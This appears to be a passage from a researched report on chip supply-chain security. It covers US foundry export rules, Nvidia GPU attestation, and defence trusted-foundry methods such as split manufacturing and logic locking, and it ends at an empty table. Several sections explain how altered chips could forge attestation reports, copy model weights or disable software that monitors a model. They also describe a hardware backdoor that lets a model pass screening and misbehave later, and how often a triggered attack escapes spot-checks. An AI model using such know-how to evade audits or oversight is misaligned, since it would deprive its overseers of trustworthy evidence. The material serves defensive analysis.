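TSMC had made the first Ascend 910, so if Huawei had reused circuits from that chip, comparing its layout with the new one could have revealed similarities. It is not publicly known whether TSMC tried this or whether its contracts would have allowed it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) notes that a contract may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's confidential design file.

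In October 2023, the US government had already advised foundries to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS later concluded that a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A customer could also take unpackaged dies from the foundry and have another company combine them with memory.

### The January 2025 rule

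The new rule, often called the foundry due diligence rule, shifted the burden of proof by requiring foundries and packagers to presume that certain logic chips are restricted AI chips for data centres. The presumption covers any logic chip that is made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, or that has non-planar transistors, whose channels rise above the surface of the silicon. Unless someone rebuts the presumption, the foundry or packager needs a licence to send the chip anywhere in the world.

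BIS chose tests that the companies handling the chip can check. A foundry knows which process it used, and whoever packages the chip knows how many dies are inside. The rule estimates the number of transistors in a die as

approximate transistor count = transistors per mm² that the process can hold × area in mm²

The finished package must contain fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, presumably because ordinary chips will keep getting more complex.

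A foundry can attest to the count if it packages the chip itself outside China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Otherwise, an approved packaging and testing company must attest to it. The original list of approved companies had 24 names, including Amkor, the Taiwanese packager ASE and TSMC.

The presumption also does not apply if the US government trusts the designer. BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. A larger group counts as "authorised". These companies are headquartered in Taiwan or in certain countries friendly to the United States, have no parent company in an embargoed country, and give the foundry information that it passes on to BIS every quarter. The foundry must also complete a questionnaire about each of these customers, stating, for example, whether the final destination is a freight forwarder and whether anyone seems to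 be overpaying.

Neither status exempts an AI chip from other controls. If Nvidia tells TSMC that a chip exceeds the limits, both companies have to follow the rules for chips above those limits.

Authorised status was meant to be temporary. Companies originally had until April 2026 to apply for approval, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended the deadline to 31 December 2026. After that, a company keeps authorised status for only 180 days from its application, so a slow review could leave an honest designer neither authorised nor approved.

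### A presumption without a clear licence requirement

Within months it was unclear whether the foundry rule still had any force. Its presumption relied on a worldwide licence requirement in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that regulation.

In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this had accidentally removed the licence requirement for foundries. She warned that a foundry could once again make advanced chips for an unvetted company in Singapore or Malaysia. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called the situation ambiguous and said that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule. He asked BIS whether it had found any diversion as a result.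 No second case like Sophgo's appears to have become public.

Two other senators, Jim Banks and Andy Kim, had written to BIS in June about Chinese companies ordering custom chips through subsidiaries. They argued that controls offer "no meaningful protection" if a buyer can get around them by ordering from a foundry, according to the Miami Herald.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS released a replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Much of it deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad and with finished chips diverted through third countries. The part about foundries settles the legal question by imposing its own worldwide licence requirement. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), foundries and packagers need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer is neither approved nor authorised.

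The rule also restricts who can rely on a transistor count. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) cites the preamble, which removes this option for designers that are in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or have an ultimate parent there. These overlapping American lists of countries subject to tighter controls all include China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also describes narrowed options for chips from designers without either status.

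| Basis for rebutting the presumption | Who vouches for the chip | Under the January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | A designer that US officials have vetted | Available | Available |
| Authorised designer | A designer in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, with reports to BIS | Available | Available |
| Transistor count, with packaging by the foundry | The foundry | Available for any designer | Closed to designers in the three country groups unless approved or authorised |
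| Transistor count, with packaging by an approved company | The packager | Available for any designer | Closed to designers in the three country groups unless approved or authorised |

The 16/14-nanometre presumption dates from January 2025, although some news coverage treated it as new. For a Chinese designer, the main change is that a low transistor count no longer removes the need for a licence.

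### One phone processor under both rules

Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs a smartphone processor with a 100 mm² die for TSMC's 7-nanometre process. That process can hold about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, so the estimate for this die is 9.1 billion transistors. The presumption still applies because it depends on the process, not the chip's purpose.

Under the 2025 rule, the company could have ASE package the die in Taiwan. ASE would confirm that each package contained one die and fewer than 30 billion transistors. That confirmation would rebut the presumption, so TSMC would not need a licence on that ground.

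Now suppose the company orders 300 mm² dies and calls them phone processors, but plans to package two of them together with HBM. Each die has about 27.3 billion transistors, which is below the limit, but the package would have 54.6 billion, so an honest packager could not sign the attestation. If the company used an unlisted packager, the presumption would stand and TSMC would need a licence. The 2025 rule therefore addressed a weakness that Sophgo's order had exposed, since a customer could no longer simply take bare dies and describe the final product as it liked.

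The packager's attestation has limits too. A company could keep every package below 30 billion transistors, so that the packager would see only permitted chips, and then connect many of the packages on a circuit board. Together they would probably be slower and less efficient than one large accelerator, but they could still run AI models.

Under the November rule, TSMC needs a licence for the genuine phone processor as well, even if ASE provides the same evidence. The transistor count, measurements of the chip's performance and orders from phone makers may still support the application, but officials in Washington now make the decision, and a packager's attestation cannot replace their review.

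### The reported pause in shipments

The effects reached ordinary chips within days. The Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had held back some deliveries to Chinese customers, including smartphone chips, while they sought licences. According to Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026), the newspaper expects officials to approve consumer chips, but the wait could cause significant delays.

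Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had also paused several shipments to designers outside China while it checked whether they complied. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* quotes Nikkei's source as saying the rule would delay many chip developers worldwide and hit start-ups in Asia. According to The Vanguard USA, TSMC has not confirmed the pause. The reports don't give the number of shipments or the length of the delay.

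Holland & Knight points out that Israeli companies cannot become authorised because of their location, so they will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

### Foundries as gatekeepers

It makes sense to put this responsibility on foundries because there are few of them. Outside China, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make logic chips in volume at 7 nanometres or below, whereas finished accelerators can pass through many resellers. A foundry also holds every die it makes and can refuse to ship it. BIS gives a similar reason for collecting reports from foundries, which is that a few foundries can help verify a much larger number of designers.

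Stopping dies before they ship is far easier than recovering them later. TechInsights found TSMC dies in the Ascend 910C about a year after TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo, when it was too late to get them back.

A foundry has mixed incentives because it is supposed to investigate the customers that pay it. The threat of a large penalty helps correct this. If the estimates for Sophgo are right, the maximum penalty would be twice TSMC's revenue from the wafers. But a penalty deters less if it takes years or is never imposed.

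False declarations are a more serious problem. The 2025 rule made it harder to lie about a chip's performance, because the foundry and packager can check the process, the area and the number of dies, but a designer can still lie about who owns it. Sophgo was openly Chinese, so the November rule would prevent it from relying on a transistor count. A Singapore company with hidden Chinese owners could apparently still use an attestation from an approved packager if nobody discovered who owned it.

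Besides checking ownership records, a foundry could buy the product that the customer says it is making. TSMC has the layout file it would need to confirm that its die was inside. An order for nearly three million dies should lead to many finished products, so if almost nobody can buy one, the foundry has good reason to ask where the dies went. A careful front company could sell a few thousand genuine products as cover, so the foundry would also need to compare sales with the number of dies it had shipped. Payment records would help too, as would visits to the designer's engineers, since a company that cannot explain its own circuits probably did not design them.

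The harm to honest customers depends heavily on how quickly BIS processes licence applications. When it issued the 2025 rule, BIS expected only 375 additional applications a year. That estimate assumed that most low-risk chips would not need a licence, and the November rule removes one of the main ways to avoid needing one. A phone maker with a fixed launch date could lose a season's sales even if BIS eventually approves the chip. Chinese designers, including those whose chips have no connection to AI, will also have a stronger reason to move to domestic foundries.

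China's largest foundry, SMIC, has made 7-nanometre-class chips for Huawei since at least 2023, and American rules give it little reason to turn Huawei away. As SMIC makes more of these chips, Huawei will have less need for a front company to order from TSMC. But the apparent effort to get millions of dies from Taiwan suggests that in 2023 and 2024 Chinese factories could not make enough of them, or could not make them well or cheaply enough. Checks at foreign foundries will matter for as long as Chinese factories fall short in any of these ways.

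## What a signed report from an AI chip proves: attestation on Nvidia GPUs

A customer who rents GPUs from a cloud company has to take the company's word for which chip is doing the work. Remote attestation replaces some of that trust with a test. The customer sends the chip a challenge over the network, and the chip returns a signed report about its identity and the firmware it is running.

Nvidia offers attestation as part of confidential computing, a mode meant to hide a customer's data and models even from the company that runs the server. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations as supporting this mode. Hopper GPUs can produce signed reports, although Fleet Intelligence doesn't use them. Nvidia keeps much of the mechanism secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it on an H100 by intercepting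 messages between the GPU and its software and comparing them with Nvidia's patents.

### From a fused key to a signed report

The factory burns a different secret key into fuses on each GPU's die, and only a small security processor on the die can read it. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the GPU's signatures. Nvidia signs a certificate stating that this public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

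When the server starts, the GPU loads its firmware in stages, and each stage checks Nvidia's signature on the next before running it. On some boards, a separate controller from the American company Microchip checks the first stage. The GPU computes a hash of each important piece of firmware. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. Engineers call these firmware hashes measurements.

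The GPU then combines its secret with some of the measurements to make a second key, the attestation key:

attestation key = *F*(fused secret, firmware measurements)

The function *F* always gives the same result for the same inputs, but nobody can work backwards from the result to the secret. Loading different firmware gives the GPU a different attestation key. The GPU uses its original key to sign a certificate for the new one.

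The customer's checking software, called a verifier, sends the GPU a fresh random number, which the GPU includes in its report. According to Gu and colleagues, the report has 64 records, each containing the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and the start-up firmware. The GPU signs the report with the attestation key.

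To check the signature, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, on which the others depend. It uses its own stored copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. Finally, it downloads Nvidia's reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware versions and compares them with the measurements in the report. If they all match, the customer can let the GPU start work.

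The GPU also needs a processor from Intel or AMD that can isolate the customer's virtual machine, a software-defined computer that may share the server with others. That processor signs its own report, and the customer has to check both reports. On Blackwell, the GPU releases the keys for the session only after the checks succeed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

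### What a valid report supports

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results that a verifier can return, including whether the random number matches, whether the certificates are valid, whether the measurements agree with the reference values, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. If all the results are good, the customer has strong evidence that something holding this GPU's key has just answered and reported approved firmware in an approved configuration. *EnclaveX* (2026) goes slightly further and treats a valid report from a Hopper GPU as confirmation that Nvidia made the GPU and that it is running in confidential mode.

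This rules out ordinary problems such as a cheaper GPU passed off as an H100, firmware with a known security hole, or a machine that a technician left in debug mode. Buyers of the ProASIC3 had no comparable way to check whether its test access was closed. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Nvidia's GPUs disable the same kind of test port in confidential mode.

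The report covers only part of the GPU's state. Measuring every register and all the memory would be impractical, so Nvidia's engineers chose the registers they considered most important for security. Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million register locations from outside the protected area. In confidential mode, 1,042 of them still returned a nonzero value. Nvidia has not documented most of the registers, so the researchers could not tell whether this was harmful, and they called on the company to explain them.

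### The firms behind each assumption

| Assumption | Firms the customer relies on | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The silicon matches its design | Nvidia, its EDA and IP vendors, and TSMC | An altered GPU produces a valid report |
| Nobody copied the key at provisioning | Nvidia and any firm that handles keys for it | Another computer poses as the GPU |
| Nvidia's signing system is sound | Nvidia | An intruder certifies fake GPUs or harmful firmware |
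| The main processor protects the virtual machine | Intel or AMD | The server's operator reads data before it reaches the GPU |
| The memory only stores data | SK hynix, Samsung or Micron | A memory stack copies or changes the model's weights |

A measurement covers firmware and settings, not circuits. If a GPU contained a malicious circuit like A2, it would still load Nvidia's genuine firmware, and every hash would match its expected value. A capable attacker could also alter the circuits that compute the hashes and sign the report, so that the report showed the expected hashes whatever firmware was running.

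The risk of copying depends on where the key is generated. If the GPU generates its own key and releases only the public half, factory staff have nothing to copy. If a machine outside the GPU generates the key, whoever controls that machine could keep a copy. A million keys of typical size would fit in less than 50 megabytes. Gu and colleagues report that the key goes into the fuses during manufacture, but not where it is generated.

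Nvidia discloses a little more about BlueField-3, a chip that handles network traffic in servers. Its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the factory installs one of the chip's certificates during production, in memory that nobody can later overwrite. But a certificate is public, so a customer can't tell from this who could have seen the secret key.

Trust is most concentrated in Nvidia's signing system, because Nvidia certifies the keys, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke. A wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, shows that anyone can download the reference values for each product and firmware release. Customers can compare these values with a GPU's report but can't recompute most of them from source code, because most of the firmware is closed source.

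A check through another company's verifier may still depend on Nvidia. When a customer asks Intel's verification service to check an Nvidia GPU, Intel checks its own processor's report and forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia. The separate controllers on Nvidia's boards likewise support only certificates that lead back to Nvidia's root, according to Nvidia (2025).

Signing systems sometimes fail. In 2022 intruders stole two expired Nvidia certificates for signing Windows software, and criminals used them to make malware look genuine. Those certificates were not used for GPU attestation, and there is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the attestation keys.

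Attackers can also break the main processor's protections without touching the server. In 2026, researchers showed that a flaw in AMD's protections let a malicious cloud operator forge reports remotely, as Tom's Hardware describes. The researchers say AMD has released fixes.

The memory makers are easy to overlook. A GPU has to keep a model's weights unencrypted in its memory to use them, and Nvidia relies on the package to keep outsiders from reaching the connections between the GPU and its memory. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's protections do not cover an attacker who opens the package to probe the memory. But a supplier of the memory's base die would not need to open the package, because its circuit is already inside.

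### What the makers say about physical attacks

In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that weakened the guarantees of confidential computing on Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the latest attack outside the lab.

Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that these physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Nvidia said that physical security at the data centre, together with protections such as Intel's, reduced the risk to its GPUs, according to Goodin's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave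 defenses* (2025).

Nvidia promises somewhat more than that in its own documents. Two months before the announcements by Intel and AMD, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed "basic physical attacks" as in scope and "sophisticated" ones as out of scope. One of their stated goals was to stop a device placed on the connection to the server's main memory from leaking data. Nvidia depends on the Intel or AMD processor to protect that memory, and both companies exclude this threat, so Nvidia can't meet the goal alone.

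A customer therefore needs to know who can reach the server. It is reasonable to trust a large cloud company with guards and vetted staff, but much less reasonable to trust an unknown operator. The signed report does not show which of the two has the machine, though a separate location check might help.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

The hardware root of trust is the part of a chip that holds the key and attests to everything else. The H100's is a closed Nvidia design. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) discusses those of two other companies: Google's Titan, which supports its TPUs, and Microsoft's Cerberus. Two other projects publish their designs instead.

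OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, is a design for a complete security chip that engineers can also build into a larger chip. lowRISC coordinates the project, and its processor is a version of Ibex, the core with the privilege rule. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started in 2022, is a smaller block for use inside processors and accelerators. Nvidia's involvement does not mean that its current GPUs contain Caliptra.

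Anyone can read the RTL code of both designs and look for a command that would release the key. An undocumented test function like the ProASIC3's would be much harder to hide in public code. Researchers can simulate the circuits, run them on an FPGA and try to prove properties such as "no firmware can read the device secret". They can also compile the published firmware themselves and compare its hash with the one in a chip's report, so they don't have to trust the maker's reference value.

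Caliptra also offers some protection against copied keys. The owner can add random data to the fuses after delivery, and the chip derives a second identity from this data and the factory's secret. Someone who kept a copy of the factory's secret could not calculate the second identity without the owner's data. This protection only works if the owner records the new identity and later checks the chip against it, and if the circuit that combines the two secrets works as specified.

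Publishing the source does not show that the finished circuit matches it. A chipmaker takes the RTL code, adds its own fuses, memories and source of random numbers, and runs synthesis with a foundry's cell library. The netlist and layout normally stay secret, partly because they contain the foundry's confidential data, so outsiders have no reference to compare the silicon against. Dorschel and colleagues made their cell exchanges in layouts of Ibex, whose source has been public for years. OpenTitan makes such an exchange harder by running two copies of the processor and raising an alarm if their outputs differ, but an attacker at the foundry could try to change both copies or the alarm.

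A small root of trust is at least more practical to inspect than a whole GPU. If it covered 1 mm² of the die, photographing it would take about a day and a half at the speed the Bochum team achieved on its 28-nanometre chip. If the chipmaker gave a laboratory the block's layout, the laboratory could check a few samples for changes to the masks. Nobody appears to have published such a check of an OpenTitan or Caliptra chip. Such a check would also not detect changes to the rest of the GPU, where the model runs.

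### Which model ran, and where the weights went

The measurements in a GPU's signed report cover only firmware and settings, so the report does not identify the AI model running on the GPU. Evidence about the model has to come from the main processor's report, which includes a hash of the software the virtual machine loaded at launch.

Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that a developer ran an agreed model. The developer prepares a virtual machine with a start-up program that hashes the weights and stops if the result differs from an agreed value, as it would if even one weight had changed. The auditor reads the program's code, builds the same virtual machine and notes its hash. If that hash later appears in a valid report, the auditor knows that the agreed program started and would have accepted only the agreed weights.

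This method has limits even if all the hardware is sound. The report describes only the launch, so the auditor also has to check that the program can't load another model afterwards. The user needs a secure connection tied to the virtual machine in the report, because the operator could otherwise show a valid report from one server and send answers from another.

Establishing that the weights are confidential is harder. On Blackwell, encryption protects them in the server's main memory, on the way to the GPU and between GPUs. In the Hopper mode that gives one customer eight GPUs, traffic between the GPUs is not encrypted, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. An auditor therefore needs to know the GPU's generation and mode. Gu and colleagues found that an H100 encrypts the contents of its control messages but leaves much of the information about them readable. An operator could use that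 information to follow some of the GPU's activity, which is far less serious than reading the weights.

No report can show that the weights never leaked from somewhere else. An employee may have copied them before the server started, or the developer may run the same model on other hardware. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a Substack post by elsiejang1, points out that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia with different security designs, and that weights are only as safe as the least secure of them. Valid reports from every Nvidia GPU would not cover the Amazon and Google chips.

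An auditor may also want to know whether a developer ran a safety test on the same hardware it later deployed. A virtual machine containing both the model and the test could sign the test results, and the developer could store the GPUs' reports with those results. Each report identifies an individual GPU, so the auditor could compare the chips and firmware used for the test with those in service. Governments that used this method to check compliance with an AI agreement would also have to trust the companies that vouch for the hardware.

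In practice, most of the chips that run a deployed model won't be the ones it was tested on. A developer might test a model on 64 GPUs and deploy it on 50,000, and the auditor would have to assume that GPUs of the same type behave alike. They usually do, but at the rate of silent data corruption that Google and Meta found, about 50 of the 50,000 would be faulty. If the developer tests on Nvidia GPUs and deploys on Google's TPUs, the reports can't show that the two systems behave the same way.

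### Testing a model apart from its hardware

People who evaluate AI models generally assume that the hardware calculates what the weights specify. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) found in *HAMLOCK* that a model can pass screening on its own and still misbehave on an altered chip. They studied image classifiers on custom chips for small devices and excluded commercial GPUs. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, expects the idea to extend to language models on custom accelerators and is working on it. This is good evidence that, in principle, testing the weights alone is not enough, but it does not show how likely such an attack is on a data-centre GPU.

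Testing the model alone can reveal behaviour that its weights produce, but not how an altered chip changes the model's answers, or whether someone with hidden access to the processor can copy the weights or turn off the software that monitors the model. It also can't cover firmware that the operator installs after the test. Attestation can help detect firmware changes, but an altered chip can still produce a valid report.

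Repeating the safety test on the deployed servers would test the model and the chip together, but it would almost certainly miss a rare trigger, as a factory test would.

The operator could also recheck some real requests on a different company's accelerator while the system is in use. A small rounding difference between the two chips can lead a language model to choose another word and then write a different answer. The operator would therefore have to give both chips the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to each next word. If the operator rechecks a random 1% of requests and an attacker uses the trigger *k* times, the chance of rechecking at least one of those requests is

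1 − 0.99ᵏ

This reaches 50% after 69 uses. An attacker who needs the trigger only once would escape the check 99 times out of 100.

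## The US defence approach: from trusted factories to levels of assurance

The US Defense Department worried about tampered chips long before AI accelerators became important. At first, it tried to control who made the chips for its weapons and communications. As chipmaking has moved to companies it cannot control, it has had to rely more on evidence about the chips themselves.

### From IBM to GlobalFoundries

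The NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, used to have its own chip factory. In 2004 it decided to buy trustworthy chips from industry instead of re-equipping that factory, according to the workshop proceedings *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (National Academies, 2016). The NSA and the Pentagon set up the Trusted Foundry Program the same year. The Pentagon then signed a ten-year contract that made IBM its only provider of secure foundry services. IBM was one of the world's most advanced chipmakers, so the Pentagon got security and up-to-date technology from the same supplier.

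By 2007 the programme also covered firms that design, assemble, test and package chips. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, began accrediting them as "trusted suppliers". Accreditation let them bid for government contracts but did not guarantee them any (Blessing, 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*).

In 2012 the Department of Defense required application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) in its important systems to come from accredited suppliers. It defined ASICs as chips designed, made or adapted for a particular military use.

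The arrangement depended on IBM's willingness to keep making chips, and in 2014 IBM decided to transfer its fabs to GlobalFoundries. The government of the United Arab Emirates owned GlobalFoundries' main investor, so the US committee that reviews foreign investments had to approve the sale. The Pentagon moved its contract to GlobalFoundries' American subsidiary in 2015, with an option to renew each year until 2023.

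Ownership turned out to be a smaller problem than access to advanced chips. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes below 12 nanometres, so the Pentagon's contract could no longer guarantee it the most advanced chips. The workshop had discussed this dependence two years earlier, when the National Academies recorded that the trusted foundry model had no alternative. An official told the workshop that a new Pentagon-wide policy could take two years to write and two more to put into practice.

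The Pentagon could not use larger orders to persuade GlobalFoundries to stay at the leading edge. It now accounts for only a small part of chip demand, according to the National Defense University's *Warfighter Advantage* (2025). The Pentagon has since divided its business between GlobalFoundries and Intel. GlobalFoundries received a ten-year contract in 2023 for chips at 12 nanometres and above, and Intel received $3 billion in 2024 for the Secure Enclave programme, which is meant to supply more advanced chips.

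Neither contract gives the Pentagon a trusted source of today's leading AI accelerators. Nvidia designed Blackwell for a TSMC process. For Intel to make it, Nvidia would have to redo the physical design with Intel's process design kit and a different cell library, then test the result as a new chip.

### What accreditation checks

DMEA accredits individual services, so a company accredited for packaging may not be accredited for design. Rambus, which sells security circuits for chips, says the requirements cover the people, buildings, computer systems and subcontractors involved. DMEA looks at who can access the design files, masks and wafers, and whether the supplier can account for everyone who handled them. It also considers whether someone could steal the design or cut off the supply.

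These checks address the insider threat that makes an attack like A2 worrying. An employee who wants to add a circuit to a layout has to get past security vetting and access controls, and avoid detection in records that investigators can read afterwards.

But when DMEA accredits a plant, it does not establish what is in the chips made there. A vetted employee can still take a bribe, and an honest plant will reproduce a Trojan already in the design it receives. Accreditation also does little about design mistakes.

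The 2012 rule did not cover standard commercial chips, which one workshop participant said make up most of the microelectronics in the Pentagon's mission-critical systems. The ProASIC3 is an example, since Actel sold the same chip to many customers, including military ones. A commercial Nvidia GPU would fall outside the rule for the same reason.

### Splitting the chip between two factories

If the most advanced foundry isn't accredited, a designer can try to use it without giving it the whole design. In split manufacturing, that foundry makes the transistors and perhaps the lowest layers of wiring, and a plant the designer trusts adds the upper layers. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded work on this in its Trusted Integrated Circuits programme, and in 2016 the Air Force's space centre was considering it as a replacement for the trusted foundry.

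For the privilege rule from Ibex, the untrusted plant would see an OR gate, an inverter and an AND gate among millions of others, but not the wires that join them. An attacker there could still swap an inverter for a buffer, but would not know which inverter belongs to the privilege check. Someone trying to install A2 would have similar trouble finding the bit that stores the processor's mode.

Suppose the upper layers contain ten hidden wires, each running from one of ten outputs to one of ten inputs. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1, or 3,628,800, ways to connect them, and with twenty wires there are about 2.4 billion billion. These figures exaggerate the protection, because design software places connected cells close together to keep the wires short. If an attacker can narrow each output down to two nearby inputs, at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities remain for the ten wires. Published attacks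 on split manufacturing use such clues. A designer can place cells less predictably, but this lengthens the wires, which makes the chip slower and less efficient.

Workshop participants heard that splitting a chip's manufacture at an earlier stage gives more security because the untrusted plant makes less of the wiring. The trusted plant must then make more of it, including the finer layers near the transistors. If the split comes early enough, the trusted plant needs equipment nearly as advanced as the untrusted plant's, and the method loses much of its purpose.

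Split manufacturing makes it harder for the untrusted plant to steal the design or alter a chosen circuit. That plant also gains little from making extra wafers, because they don't work without the upper wiring. The method does not help if a Trojan is already in the design, or if the attacker gets the full layout from someone else. It cannot prevent crude sabotage, such as weakening transistors across the chip so it fails early.

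Splitting production between two plants also faces commercial obstacles. The leading foundry would have to release half-finished wafers, and the second plant would have to align its wiring with the features already on them. If too few dies worked, as happened with Blackwell in 2024, each plant could blame the other. No company appears to make AI accelerators this way.

### Locking the logic with a key

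Logic locking lets one foundry make the entire chip without knowing a secret that the chip needs to work. The designer adds gates with extra inputs, called key bits. After manufacture, someone the designer trusts stores their correct values in the chip's memory.

One XOR gate, whose output is 1 when its two inputs differ, is enough to show the idea. In the privilege rule, *a* and *b* are the two address bits, and an inverter flips *m*, which is 1 in machine mode and 0 in user mode. To lock the rule, the designer replaces that inverter with an XOR gate and connects the gate's second input to a key bit, *k*:

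illegal = (*a* OR *b*) AND (*m* XOR *k*)

| Who tries to use a machine-level register | Result with *k* = 1, the right key | Result with *k* = 0, the wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| User program (*m* = 0) | 1, so the processor refuses | 0, so the processor allows it |
| Machine-level code (*m* = 1) | 0, so the processor allows it | 1, so the processor refuses |

With the right key, the XOR gate behaves like the inverter it replaced, but a wrong key makes it pass *m* through unchanged, and the chip fails as soon as someone switches it on. The foundry can see the XOR gate in the layout but cannot tell from it whether the designer needed an inverter there.

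A foundry could guess a single key bit, so a designer would use many. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and trying a billion a second would take about 10²² years, so the lock seemed secure.

In 2015 Subramanyan, Ray and Malik published an attack that avoids trying keys one at a time. The attacker needs the locked netlist, which a foundry can reconstruct from the layout, and a working chip with the right key inside. The attack uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, and proceeds as follows:

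1. The solver looks for an input to which two possible keys would give different outputs.
2. The attacker feeds that input to the working chip and records the output.
3. The solver discards every key that would have given a different output.
4. The attacker repeats these steps until no input can separate the remaining keys. Any of them will then make the chip work correctly.

An attacker can find the key to the one-gate lock with a single test. They run a user program that tries to write to a machine-level register on a working chip. The chip blocks the write, so *k* must be 1. If each test rules out half of the remaining keys, a 128-bit lock takes about 128 tests.

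The early schemes were vulnerable because a wrong key spoiled the output for many inputs. Designers wanted this because it made a stolen chip useless, but it also let attackers rule out a huge number of keys with each correct answer. Some later schemes let attackers rule out only one key or a few with each answer. A chip with a wrong key then worked almost perfectly, and attackers found ways to recognise the added circuit and remove it from the netlist.

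The 2015 attack also relies on the scan chain, a test connection that lets engineers read and set a chip's internal storage elements. A designer can close this connection after testing, but this makes faults harder to diagnose later. Rekhi and colleagues cite other attacks that need only the chip's ordinary inputs and outputs, so closing the scan chain would not stop every attack.

Logic locking is better suited to rare military chips than to products that Nvidia sells by the million. A foundry that wanted to unlock a commercial AI accelerator could buy a working one, but an attacker may struggle to get a working sample of a chip made only for one missile.

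A logic lock that resists attack discourages a foundry from selling surplus chips or copying the design, and makes a targeted Trojan harder to plan. It doesn't stop someone at the foundry from changing a gate whose purpose they already understand. The designer and whoever loads the keys also know the secret, and the design software that inserted the key gates may have access to it.

### Licensed blocks and design software

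Both methods are designed for threats that begin at the foundry, but a licensed IP block can bring a Trojan into the chip much earlier. The chip's own designers will then connect the block, test it and send it to the foundry as part of their design. Such a block may have wide access to the rest of the chip. A memory controller, for example, handles every program's data.

The buyer often has little to inspect. If the IP vendor supplies readable RTL code, an engineer can look for logic that the documentation doesn't explain, such as a comparison with one specific 64-bit number. Some vendors encrypt their code so that only the design software can read it, and others deliver a finished layout. In both cases, the buyer can still test the block's behaviour, but the tests are very unlikely to activate a well-chosen trigger.

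The defence laboratories have a process for reviewing these blocks. The laboratories belong to the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a group of Pentagon organisations that helps weapons programmes check hardware and software. *Third-Party IP Review Process*, which the NSA published in three versions in 2022 and 2023, sets out how engineers should examine licensed blocks for Trojans, according to SoS-VO's *NSA Releases Series on Protecting DOD Microelectronics From Adversary Influence*. It was part of a series on programmable chips called FPGAs.

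This review looks for Trojans in the design itself, which neither supplier accreditation nor silicon imaging does. But it depends on people recognising suspicious code, and a weak random number generator or a careless access check may look like an ordinary mistake. Engineers can also seldom prove that a complex block has no unwanted function.

A designer can also limit what a suspicious block can reach. If a licensed video decoder needs one region of memory, a small circuit between the decoder and the rest of the chip can reject requests for any other region. The designer then has to trust that small circuit instead of the entire decoder. Limiting access is harder for a block that needs wide access to do its job, such as the memory controller.

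EDA software creates a different risk because it rewrites the design at every step. A doctored synthesis program could add a few gates to the netlist, and a doctored checking program could fail to report them. *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), the NSA's guidance for FPGAs, lists tampering with the vendor's design software as a threat.

One remedy is to use one company's program to produce the netlist and another's to compare it with the RTL code, so that an attacker would have to compromise both. The design house can also use a different company's program to check the finished layout. But only a few companies sell design software for the most advanced chips, and an intruder on the design house's computers might be able to alter several programs at once. The recent NSA guidance therefore also covers protecting those computers, limiting who can change which files, and storing approved versions.

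### NIST's collusion scores

The Trusted Foundry Program first focused on the factory, but the designer may be the more dangerous insider. Rekhi and colleagues tried to compare the two in 2025. They imagined a designer, a manufacturer and an integrator (who combines the designer's circuits with licensed ones) colluding to insert Trojans. They gave this group a threat score of 10, then removed one member at a time.

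| Who works together | Threat score |
|---|---|
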